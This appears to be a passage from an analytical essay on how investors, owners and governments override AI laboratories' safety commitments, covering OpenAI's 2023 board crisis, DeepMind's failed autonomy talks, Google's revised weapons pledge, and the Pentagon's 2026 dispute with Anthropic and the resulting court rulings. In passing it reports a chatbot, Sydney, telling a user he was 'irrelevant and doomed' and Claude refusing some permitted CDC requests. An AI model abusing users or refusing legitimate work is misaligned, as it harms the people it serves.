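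Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified in Musk's lawsuit on 11 May 2026 that OpenAI's directors had never properly explained the firing to him, and he called their handling of it "amateur city." He said he was "very worried that the employees were all going to leave en masse" (The American Bazaar, 2026), which would have been bad for both companies. According to the outlet's other report on his testimony, Microsoft had a backup plan. Within 24 hours of the firing, it had finished the legal work for a subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and potentially a large part of the staff. The subsidiary would therefore have been ready before most employees had signed anything.

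Microsoft's executives also had views on who should replace the directors. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* describes a trial exhibit, a text thread from November 2023 in which Nadella, Altman, Microsoft's president Brad Smith and its chief technology officer Kevin Scott weighed candidates for a new OpenAI board. Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, who had once run Google's cloud business. She did not join the board. The thread shows an investor and a chief executive discussing who should supervise that chief executive, which is hard to reconcile with a board designed to resist investors. It doesn't prove that Microsoft had a veto.

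Microsoft's influence is hard to separate from that of the employees, who had their own reasons to want Altman back. The board had given them almost no explanation for firing him. Many held shares, and a planned sale of employee shares, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, would probably have fallen through if the company collapsed. McCauley testified that the directors had heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and saying, "There's been an evil coup." Murati, who had her own complaints about Altman, supported his return because she believed the company might fall apart.

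The employees could also have gone elsewhere. *Nadella's Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft's Deep Stake in OpenAI* (Redmond Channel Partner, 2026) cites the *Wall Street Journal* as reporting that Nadella feared Altman or his team might join a rival such as Google or start a competitor. If that fear was reasonable, the directors would have faced mass departures even without Microsoft.

Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat much easier to believe. Suppose, for illustration, that Altman's return is worth $50,000 to an engineer and that resigning would cost her $200,000 in lost pay while she looks for work. She will complain but not resign. If Microsoft then guarantees her a similar job with the same colleagues, resigning costs her almost nothing, and even a mild preference for Altman is enough to make her leave. Signing a letter is easier than resigning, so the 95 percent who signed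 surely included people who would have stayed, though the directors could not tell how many.

The offer also changed what the directors could achieve by holding out. The employees' letter alleged that the board had told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. That position makes some sense if closing a dangerous company stops its work, but here the work would have moved to Microsoft. Microsoft already had the data centres and broad rights to OpenAI's technology, as Nadella had pointed out publicly, and it would now have had the researchers too, with no nonprofit board above them. A director who cared only about safety could reasonably have concluded that an OpenAI under Altman was the safer outcome.

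The employees therefore supplied most of the pressure, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Whether that amounts to an override depends on what would have happened without the offer. The directors might have held out against a slower, more scattered exodus, but they had few allies and had not explained themselves, so they might also have lost. Microsoft's offer contributed to the result, but the evidence does not establish that it was necessary.

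Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff was not coercion in the sense used here, because OpenAI had no entitlement to keep them and Microsoft was as free as any other company to hire them. Cutting off computing power that it owed to OpenAI would have been coercion. Nadella testified that Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's intellectual property but did not control the company. His testimony describes formal authority accurately, but it is incomplete under Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority, because the directors kept the formal right to decide but lost effective control of the decision.

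Microsoft's position deserves some sympathy. It had built major products on OpenAI's models, it had to protect its shareholders, and it learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public did. Quartz (2026) reports Nadella's testimony that the arrangement was commercial from the beginning, not a gift, and that Microsoft had expected promotional benefits in return for cheap computing. But Microsoft knew when it invested that a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, so it had accepted the risk that the nonprofit would one day make a decision it disliked.

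Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience with safety. In 2024 OpenAI dissolved her team, which studied the company's readiness for highly capable AI, and its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping such systems under human control. Campbell thought OpenAI would have difficulty achieving its mission without that work. OpenAI dissolved the teams after the board's defeat, but that doesn't show that the old board would have prevented it.

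### Refusing to entrench: DeepMind's negotiations with Google

An owner may leave a laboratory alone for years and still refuse to give up the power to interfere. Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014 and agreed as part of the deal to set up an ethics board, whose members it never publicly named. DeepMind's managers then spent years negotiating for a firmer commitment.

The *Wall Street Journal* revealed the failed talks in May 2021. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) reproduces the main findings. The founders had wanted, among other ideas, a legal structure like those used by nonprofit groups, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as what they were trying to build. In April 2021, co-founder Demis Hassabis told staff on a video call that the effort was over, and DeepMind told them that Google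 had called off the talks. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses.

One reported version of the plan would have given DeepMind a board of nine, with three members from DeepMind, three from Google's parent company, Alphabet, and three independents. If the board decided by simple majority, it would have needed five votes, so neither company could have outvoted the other without at least two of the independents. That would have been entrenchment in the full sense, provided that Alphabet did not also choose the independents. A board made up mostly of Google executives may give excellent advice, but it entrenches nothing, because Google can overrule it or change its members until it agrees.

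By refusing DeepMind the independent control it wanted, Google kept the means to override DeepMind's commitments later. Strictly speaking, this was not yet an override, because DeepMind had not publicly promised anyone that it would be independent. The refusal still belongs with the other forms because it made everything DeepMind promised afterwards depend on its owner's goodwill. Baker and colleagues would regard the whole history as informal delegation.

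Google had a strong case. It had bought DeepMind outright and was funding it. DeepMind's accounts for 2019 show a loss of £477 million, and its parent group wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed that year. Under the nine-member plan, Alphabet could have kept paying such sums to a company it could not direct, and it would still have faced the risk of lawsuits and regulatory action over products it built from DeepMind's work. Outside directors also do not guarantee caution, since they may know little about the technology and their judgment may be no better than the owner's.

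These objections count against giving up control of the entire company, but they are weaker against giving up a single, carefully defined power. For example, Alphabet could have given the independents a veto over military uses without letting them set DeepMind's budget. The public accounts don't make clear whether the two sides seriously discussed anything so narrow, and they cover DeepMind's side more fully than Alphabet's. The *Journal*'s sources described the founders' plans and a call to DeepMind's staff, and Mallaby (2026), in *The Infinity Machine*, had what his publisher calls "unprecedented access" to Hassabis.

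Even legal independence might not have been enough for DeepMind. Two and a half years after the talks collapsed, OpenAI's board had most of the formal authority that DeepMind's founders had wanted, but it could not uphold its most important decision, the firing of CEO Sam Altman. A separate DeepMind would still have depended on Alphabet for money and computers.

### Absorbing: DeepMind's health team

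A dominant party absorbs a commitment when it takes over the people or the project the commitment was about. The organisation that made the commitment then stops doing the work, without having to withdraw its promise.

DeepMind's health division built Streams, an app that alerted hospital staff to signs of acute kidney injury. The Royal Free London hospital trust, part of Britain's National Health Service (NHS), gave DeepMind the identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients to develop the app. Many people objected that the data had gone to a Google company. DeepMind replied that it operated separately from Google and would never link patient data to Google's accounts, products or services. In 2016 it also appointed a panel of nine unpaid outsiders to examine the division's work and report publicly each year. Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, chaired the panel.

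The scrutiny was substantive. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner, the UK's data-protection regulator, ruled that the Royal Free, the hospital legally responsible for the records, had broken data-protection law by handing them over. The panel criticised DeepMind in reports it published in 2017 and 2018.

In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google, which was building its own health business, and that the panel would close. DeepMind said a panel built to oversee a British company's work with the NHS was unlikely to suit a global operation. Julia Powles, a legal scholar who had studied the Royal Free agreement, accused DeepMind of breaking its promise to keep Google at a distance. DeepMind answered that the hospitals still controlled their data and that none of it would move without their agreement. The transfer took until September 2019, while the hospitals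 negotiated new contracts with Google, and at least one hospital, Yeovil, did not sign.

The two sides were talking about different promises. DeepMind had made a narrow promise not to connect patient records to Google's accounts and products, and no public evidence shows that anyone broke it. It had also given a broader assurance that a separate company, overseen by independent reviewers, would run the service, which ended with the transfer. Patients who had worried about Google in 2016 could fairly feel that DeepMind had answered them with an arrangement that lasted less than three years.

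It is hard to say whether Google overrode DeepMind here or DeepMind changed its mind. DeepMind's leaders presented the move as a way to bring Streams to many more hospitals, and they may have meant it, since a research laboratory is not an obvious place to run a product that needs round-the-clock support. But a subsidiary's public enthusiasm for its parent's plan is weak evidence of what it would have chosen alone. The documents that would settle the question, such as the first proposal for the transfer and any objections to it, are not public.

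Google could also argue that the change made responsibility clearer. After the transfer, the hospitals had contracts directly with the company that controlled the service and could hold it to them. This is a fair point about data protection, but the contracts didn't replace a panel whose job was to ask questions that no contract covered.

The data was fairly well protected because Google needed the hospitals' agreement, and Yeovil's decision shows that a hospital could refuse. Nobody outside the two companies had a similar say over the panel, which DeepMind had created voluntarily and was free to close.

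### Rewriting: Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract under which Google's AI analysed drone footage. Google responded with AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons or other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

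On 4 February 2025 Google published new principles without the list. In a joint post explaining the change, Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, cited a global competition for leadership in AI. They argued that democracies should lead AI development, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on national security, among other things. Google replaced the specific prohibitions with promises of human oversight, due diligence and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

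Google was reversing its own promise, and no other party is known to have ordered it to. Only DeepMind, by then Google's main AI laboratory, could have been overridden. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a commentary on a later essay by Hassabis, reports that he sold DeepMind on the condition that its technology would not be used for purposes such as autonomous weapons, and contrasts this with the terms on which Google has since supplied its models to the Pentagon. Some DeepMind employees also wanted to keep the old limits, and in May 2024 nearly 200 of them signed a letter urging Google to give up its military contracts.

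But Hassabis signed the 2025 post himself. He may have changed his mind, as the post implies, in which case there was no override. Or he may have concluded that he could not win and that it was better to stay. An outsider cannot tell which. This is a general problem with rewritten commitments, because the subordinate partner usually helps announce the new text and so is on record as consenting, whether or not it had a choice.

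Rewriting a commitment also makes later conduct look compliant. If Google had kept the list and then supplied a weapons programme, critics could have shown that the contract broke the pledge. Now they can only argue about whether the contract respects "widely accepted principles," a much vaguer standard.

Google, as the owner, has a better case here than owners usually have when they rewrite commitments. A company may properly change a policy it adopted voluntarily, and Google did so openly and gave its reasons. Google is also the one that answers to courts and shareholders for what it sells. Many people who dislike autonomous weapons would still want a democratic government to have good software for defending its networks. That argument supports revising the prohibitions, perhaps substantially, but it does less to explain why Google removed them altogether.

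### Which overrides outsiders could have noticed in time

If beneficiaries notice an override early enough, their objections might still change something. The public's chances of noticing in time differed a good deal among the five cases.

A public sign of the Indian test appeared almost at once. On 23 November 2022, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that a Microsoft chatbot named Sydney had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed." Fortune (2023) found the post three months later and could not authenticate the exchange, though Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a forerunner of the new Bing. There is no proof that this conversation used GPT-4. Even if it did, the user could see that the chatbot was behaving badly but had no way to know which model he was talking to or whether a safety board had cleared it. If the companies had published each clearance with the model's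 name and the date, anyone who looked could have seen that a clearance was missing.

The end of DeepMind's negotiations was even better hidden, because the talks were confidential and the public heard of them only after they had failed. The one earlier clue was that Google, which had agreed to an ethics board in 2014, still had not named its members years later. Without names, outsiders had nobody on the board to question, and they could have treated Google's silence as a warning even without knowing about the talks.

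By contrast, millions of people followed OpenAI's crisis hour by hour, but they had no vote, and the directors had given them almost no reasons for taking a side. Their attention would have been more useful earlier. OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft's computers had been public knowledge since 2019, and a reader of the previous year's news could have asked how a board would enforce an unpopular decision against the company that supplied its computers.

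Anyone who compared Google's new page with an archived copy of the old one could see the changes on the day they were made, but by then the new text was already in force. A promise to publish such changes three months ahead would have placed little burden on Google and given employees, customers and legislators time to respond.

Only DeepMind's health team gave outsiders real warning, with about ten months between the announcement and the completed transfer. The hospitals used that time to negotiate, because Google needed their signatures. Patients learned of the plan when the rest of the public did, and Google did not need their signatures.

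## Coercion by a state: the Pentagon and Anthropic

Microsoft and Google could use contracts, ownership and job offers, so neither had to threaten its partner. A government that is only a customer has fewer ways to apply pressure without threats. If a supplier refuses its terms, the government can buy elsewhere or penalize the supplier. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic three days to lift its last two limits on the military use of Claude. Anthropic refused. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told military contractors to stop all business with the company.

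### Threats, offers and entitlements

Whether a threat counts as coercion depends on what its target is entitled to. This test comes from a philosophical debate about how threats differ from offers. Robert Nozick's essay *Coercion* (1969) distinguishes them by comparing the result of a proposal with what would have happened if nobody had made it. Refusing a threat leaves its target worse off than that baseline, while accepting an offer leaves its target better off.

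"What would have happened" can mean either what the target could predict or what others owed it. Nozick imagined a slave-owner who beats a slave every morning and proposes to skip the next beating in return for a favour. This is an offer compared with the slave's usual day, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat him. Nozick thought the second comparison should prevail in this case because the slave himself would choose it. Alan Wertheimer, whose book *Coercion* (1987) draws on court decisions in areas such as contracts and confessions, always used the target's entitlements as the baseline. He added that someone who gives in can plead coercion only if they had no reasonable alternative.

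Suppose a ministry buys software from a start-up for $10 million a year and wants it to drop a safety limit. Threatening not to renew the contract might ruin the start-up, but it isn't coercive, because the start-up has no right to next year's order. Threatening to tell the start-up's private customers to leave is coercive, because their business isn't the ministry's to give or withhold. This is true even if those customers pay only $1 million a year, a tenth of what the start-up would lose if the ministry didn't renew.

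If coercion is defined by what each party is entitled to, people who disagree about what a government owes its suppliers will also disagree about whether it coerced them, so the definition cannot be used to settle their argument. Judging a threat only against what the threatened party would otherwise expect to happen would avoid this problem. But a customer of two years would then be coercing its supplier whenever it threatened to leave, and a bully who was harsh every day would never coerce anyone. For companies and governments, the law at least provides a public answer to who is entitled to what, though two courts read it differently in this case.

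On either philosopher's account, a target is coerced only if it also gives in to the coercive threat. Anthropic held out, so the Pentagon at most attempted coercion. Anthropic also continued to keep its commitment, so the Pentagon did not override that commitment.

### Two limits and a deadline

The main record of the dispute is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out largely uncontested facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret work, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The agencies' terms of use were looser than the public's, allowing them to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and even for offensive cyber operations.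 But the terms always forbade the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision.

In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to replace all its usage restrictions with an any-lawful-use clause, which lets the customer use a model for any purpose the law allows. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in emails that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal decisions, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated when writing existing laws. He repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include the clause.

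The two limits were purely contractual, so the dispute was about what the Department was permitted to do. Judge Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the limits. Once it had delivered a model to the Department's systems, Anthropic could not see what users asked, alter the model or shut it down. Any new version had to pass the Department's own tests first. The Department could therefore have broken either limit without Anthropic finding out.

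Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, the day Anthropic's revised safety policy, which dropped the pledge to pause, took effect. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said the Department had many other vendors, which would never hold a veto over it. If Anthropic did not accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February, the Department would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Department, anyone affiliated with the Department, or any other agency. Or the Department might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

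### Which acts were coercive

The Department did not coerce Anthropic by declining to buy from it, because it owed Anthropic no future contract. Judge Lin, who ruled for Anthropic on almost everything else, wrote that the Department was free to choose its AI vendor. Hegseth's January order was also a rule about purchasing. Ending the existing agreement early is a slightly harder case, since Anthropic had some claim to what it promised, but the parties could have settled that like any other contract dispute. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, points out that the Department did not use ordinary procurement channels to end the relationship.

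The ultimatum of 24 February combined this legitimate threat with a much more doubtful one, to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. The Department uses that designation to protect the military from products that someone might tamper with. Signing a new contract would not obviously remove such a danger from Claude, and without the danger the Department had no ground for the designation. Hegseth did not suggest at the meeting that Claude was insecure.

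The government answers that the limits themselves were the danger. A supplier that objects to certain uses might train its objections into the next model, and one that had accepted every lawful use would have less reason to. This argument is coherent, but the government's own lawyers weakened it by telling the court that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model whatever its contract allowed. Judge Lin took this as a concession that signing would not have spared the company. A threat gives its target a reason to comply only if complying averts the harm, so on her reading Anthropic would have gained very little by giving up its limits.

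Of the five acts, only the warning about the Defense Production Act threatened an override. This law, passed in 1950, lets the president direct private production for national defence. Using it would have stopped Anthropic from keeping its commitment, whereas the other four acts made keeping it costly. Whether the warning was coercive depends on whether the law lets the government remove usage restrictions from a contract. If it does, Anthropic was not entitled to refuse, and Hegseth was giving notice of a lawful order. If it does not, he was threatening to take something he had no authority to take. No court has decided this question in the dispute because the government never carried out the threat.

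A court asked to decide the matter would probably also have heard a constitutional objection. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, contends that the Pentagon's demand would have required new Claude models willing to take part in mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. Because Anthropic trains Claude on a written statement of values, Özden argues, forcing the company to build such models would be compelled speech, which the Supreme Court restricted in *303 Creative v. Elenis*. The argument is stronger against an order to retrain Claude than against an order to delete two terms from a contract. If the limits were purely contractual, deleting those terms may have been all the government needed.

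Trump's order to all federal agencies came at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline. An agency may stop using a product it dislikes, but a company is entitled to be considered for contracts on the same terms as anyone else, and federal rules normally require notice and a hearing before the government bars a contractor. Anthropic got neither, and the order left it below its baseline. Within days, agencies including the Treasury, the State Department and the nuclear regulator were cutting off Claude, although much of their work has nothing to do with weapons or surveillance. The order punished Anthropic for having refused, but Trump also made a new threat of "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during a six-month phase-out.

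The ban on contractors is the clearest case. A little over an hour after Trump's post, Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic." Read literally, the ban would have stopped a shipbuilder from using Claude to answer its customers' emails. The government later conceded that no statute authorised the ban. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that the government's lawyers told the court contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Department.

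But Hegseth had not withdrawn the ban when Judge Lin ruled six months later, and she noted that the Department could enforce it quietly by denying new contracts to companies that ignored it. Contractors therefore had a reason to obey the ban even though the government no longer defended it. Law firms warned their clients to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic, and more than 100 of its business customers contacted the company with doubts about what would happen if they stayed.

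### Two laws and two rulings

On 3 March, the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts. It brought one challenge in an ordinary trial court in California. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that the other law allows a petition directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. The two laws define a supply chain risk in similar terms, but differences between the definitions decided the cases.

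| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation upheld, 2 to 1 |

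Judge Lin held that § 3252 covers hidden acts such as planting malicious code, not openly insisting on a contract term. She also found that the Department had skipped the law's safeguards. The law required Hegseth to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not be enough, but nothing in the record showed that he had considered any. The Department's rules called for a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence. Emil Michael, an under secretary who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic, wrote it instead. His four-page memorandum is dated one business day after Hegseth announced its conclusion.

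She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment forbids. Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's rhetoric and ideology in their posts, and Michael complained in his memorandum of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press." The two limits had been in force for two years, and no one at the Department had called them a security risk. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here." He probably would not have wanted a deal with a company he thought might sabotage the military's software.

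Finally, Judge Lin found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by giving it no chance to respond. This mattered because Michael's memorandum assumed that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation, an error the company could easily have corrected. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers in issuing the order to agencies.

The D.C. Circuit had already signalled more deference. In April it refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while the case was pending. The court compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box," according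 to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which the National Law Review summarises. He reasoned that to train Claude not to perform certain tasks, as Anthropic does, is to "manipulate" its design in the plain sense of the word. Anthropic argued that Congress was concerned with bad motives, as shown by the neighbouring words "sabotage" and "maliciously." Katsas disagreed because people can manipulate a thing without meaning harm, and he read § 4713 as covering what a supplier does to a product, whatever its reasons. In a passage quoted in the Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), he wrote that the Department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might redesign Claude to refuse work the Department considered authorised. He accepted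 that § 3252 is narrower and that Judge Lin had reasonably found no hostile motive.

Katsas rejected Anthropic's other objections. In his view, the Department could remove Anthropic outright rather than slowly review every system that used Claude, and its legitimate need for speed allowed it to act first and hear Anthropic afterwards. He also concluded that the Department had removed Anthropic over the contract rather than its opinions, since it had tolerated the company's advocacy for years and kept negotiating after Amodei published his calls for limits.

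Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a general phrase at the end of a list takes its meaning from the items before it, so "otherwise manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced a restriction the government disliked, even a lawful one applied in good faith. The Clearinghouse's summary says she argued that Anthropic did meet the definition, but this appears to be an error for "did not," since she would otherwise have agreed with the majority on that point.

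Henderson has the stronger argument about consequences. The National Law Review notes that a software company able to cut off a customer for not paying could now count as a risk, as could any developer that sends updates. The majority's concern about unpredictability is justified, because even a well-meaning supplier cannot foresee everything its model will refuse. In 2025, for example, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But this concern applies to every developer's models, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other model.

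The need for speed that Katsas cited is also open to question. The Department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude and demanded that Anthropic keep supplying it in the meantime. In August the D.C. Circuit itself had ruled that Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, should have had a chance to respond before the Department labelled it a Chinese military company. Judge Lin relied on that decision.

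The two courts described different facts as well as different laws. Judge Lin was considering the contractual terms of use, while Katsas was considering the training that shapes what the model will do. Both kinds of limit exist, and Claude's training may well make it reluctant to help with some military tasks that no contract forbids. A company that wants a limit to hold has good reason to build it into the model, since the Department could ignore a purely contractual limit without being noticed. Yet under § 4713, as the majority reads it, building the limit into the model exposes the company to exclusion.

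Judge Lin and the majority also disagreed about why the government acted. Judge Lin found that it had punished Anthropic for speaking. The majority found that the Department had lawfully excluded Anthropic for refusing the contract term, and so for keeping its commitment, which is less reassuring for anyone relying on a safety commitment. The rule against retaliation would not protect a supplier that kept the same limits but never criticised anyone. Such a supplier could still rely on Judge Lin's narrow reading of § 3252, but the Department could use § 4713 instead.

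After the September ruling, the Department could keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work, but Judge Lin's judgment against the wider measures still stood. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, though the other judges could use the argument in Henderson's dissent.

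### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The government's best argument, which does not depend on sabotage, is that voters can remove the politicians who direct the armed forces but not a vendor's chief executive. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, argued that decisions about war must stay with officials accountable to the president and the public. It also argued that a vendor able to withhold or set conditions on a critical technology creates a danger even if it means no harm. A commander with minutes to act should not have to wait for a company to answer a call, but Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the Department in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits.

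A person can find this argument persuasive without supporting the administration. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* calls such limits "reverse regulation." It accepts that they are legal and common, but warns against letting private firms use their leverage to settle fundamental questions of privacy and national security. Companies also change their minds. In 2023, seven promised the Biden White House that they would test powerful models before release, and by 2025 most had quietly retreated from that promise.

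In his statement of 26 February, Amodei agreed that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The company made a narrower claim, that it knew where its own model failed and would not supply it for two purposes. Such a refusal restricts only the seller. If a manufacturer will not certify its helicopter for flight in icy conditions, the air force still makes its own decisions and can buy a different helicopter. Hegseth himself said that the Department had plenty of other vendors.

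This reply works better for weapons than for surveillance. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mostly about reliability, which a manufacturer has special knowledge of. Its objection to mass surveillance was partly a judgment that the law was outdated, and a software company has no particular authority to make that judgment for the country. But the government's appeal to accountability is also weakest on surveillance, because voters cannot punish officials for surveillance they never hear about. Congress could settle the matter with a statute binding the Department and every vendor.

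Because the government is accountable, it has a strong claim to choose its suppliers and to refuse any that want a say in operations. Accountability does not justify requiring a shipbuilder to stop buying Claude for its own office, or the housing-finance agency to give it up. Those measures did nothing to restore the Department's control over military decisions, which it could have secured by changing vendors.

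### What the refusal cost and what it prevented

Anthropic kept both limits. It estimated that if all the measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence-related clients, and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026. Anthropic made these projections as a litigant, although the government did not rebut them. The documented losses are much smaller. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and other contractors began looking for ways to drop Claude.

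Katsas observed that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since its exclusion. Judge Lin gave little weight to similar evidence of growth, because on 26 March she had suspended the measures she was reviewing. Both points are fair, since the judges were considering different measures. The § 4713 designation stayed in force throughout, so the company could evidently prosper without defence work. The ban on dealing with contractors had legal effect for less than four weeks, so it is unknown how a year of it would have affected the company.

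Anthropic was also unusually well placed to refuse. Most of its customers were private, no outside investor is known to have had the votes to make it back down, and a court stepped in 17 days after the company sued. The government also still wanted its products. In April, while government lawyers were defending the designation, White House officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with uses in cybersecurity. A start-up that sold mainly to the Pentagon would have had none of these advantages and would probably have signed.

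Judge Lin concluded that the government had set out to make a public example of Anthropic, presumably for other AI companies and defence contractors to see. Trade associations told her that their members feared the same treatment. Concern for reputation can restrain a dominant party that wants its partners' trust, but the Department may have wanted a reputation for punishing refusal. If the example worked, its main effect would be to stop other companies from proposing limits, which no court record would show.

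The refusal kept Anthropic from authorising either use, but it is much less clear whether it prevented them. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports that the military says humans make the final decisions. If both statements are true, Anthropic had little to prevent in the short term, and the Department was fighting for a freedom it had no immediate plan to use. If they are false, the Department could still pursue these uses with another developer's model, since OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic.

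Anthropic also cannot confirm that the Department respected the limits while it was using Claude. The government version of the model includes a monitoring tool that records a risk score for users' prompts. The scores might show whether anyone had tried to use Claude for surveillance, but Anthropic has no access to them.

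## The contract terms other AI developers accepted

The Pentagon could do without Anthropic partly because other developers were willing to replace it. Between February and April 2026, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's company xAI each accepted an any-lawful-use clause for classified work. OpenAI and Google still said they had the same limits as Anthropic on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Those limits are only as strong as the contract language, most of which is secret.

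xAI's terms are the least well known. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) relies on a Defense official, who confirmed the agreement the day before Hegseth delivered his ultimatum to Anthropic. xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard, but neither side published any terms.

OpenAI reached its agreement on 27 February, hours after the government broke with Anthropic. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) quotes part of the contract and paraphrases other terms. OpenAI published an amendment on 2 March.

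Google confirmed that it had extended an existing contract to classified work but did not publish the text. The reported wording comes from the news site The Information, which cited one person familiar with the matter, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*.

| | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether a use is allowed? | The Department, within the law and some specific prohibitions (published text) | The Department; Google cannot "control or veto" lawful decisions (unnamed source) | The Department, under "all lawful use" (unnamed official) |
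| Who controls the safety filters? | OpenAI (company's description) | Google, but it must adjust them on request (unnamed source) | No public information |
| Who can see the use? | OpenAI, through its filters and security-cleared staff (company's description) | Probably only the government (staff letter and press analysis) | No public information |
| What remedy exists? | OpenAI can end the contract after a breach (company's description) | None known; misuse may not be a breach (lawyer's reading) | No public information |

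### What the wording forbids

A tenant who buys a dog has broken the lease if it states that the tenant shall not keep one. But if the lease states that the flat is not intended for dogs, the landlord has expressed a preference and may have no remedy.

Google accepted the weaker kind of wording. eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* (2026) quotes it most fully. The parties agreed that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate human oversight and control." Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, told The Information that such phrasing has no legal weight, so the Department could ignore it without breaching the contract. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, said that "appropriate human oversight" need not mean that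 a person intervenes between the choice of a target and the order to fire.

The agreement also reportedly denies Google any right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions. The word "lawful" leaves Google some room to object to an illegal use. But the Department is the first to judge what is lawful, and Google could object only if it learned of the use.

OpenAI's contract says "shall not" and "will not," which create duties, but these are narrower than the limits OpenAI announced. It told the public that nobody could use its technology to direct autonomous weapons. In the contract, the Department agreed only that the system would not independently direct such weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control." If no rule requires human control, the term doesn't apply. The Department also writes its own policy, so it can loosen the limit without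 asking OpenAI.

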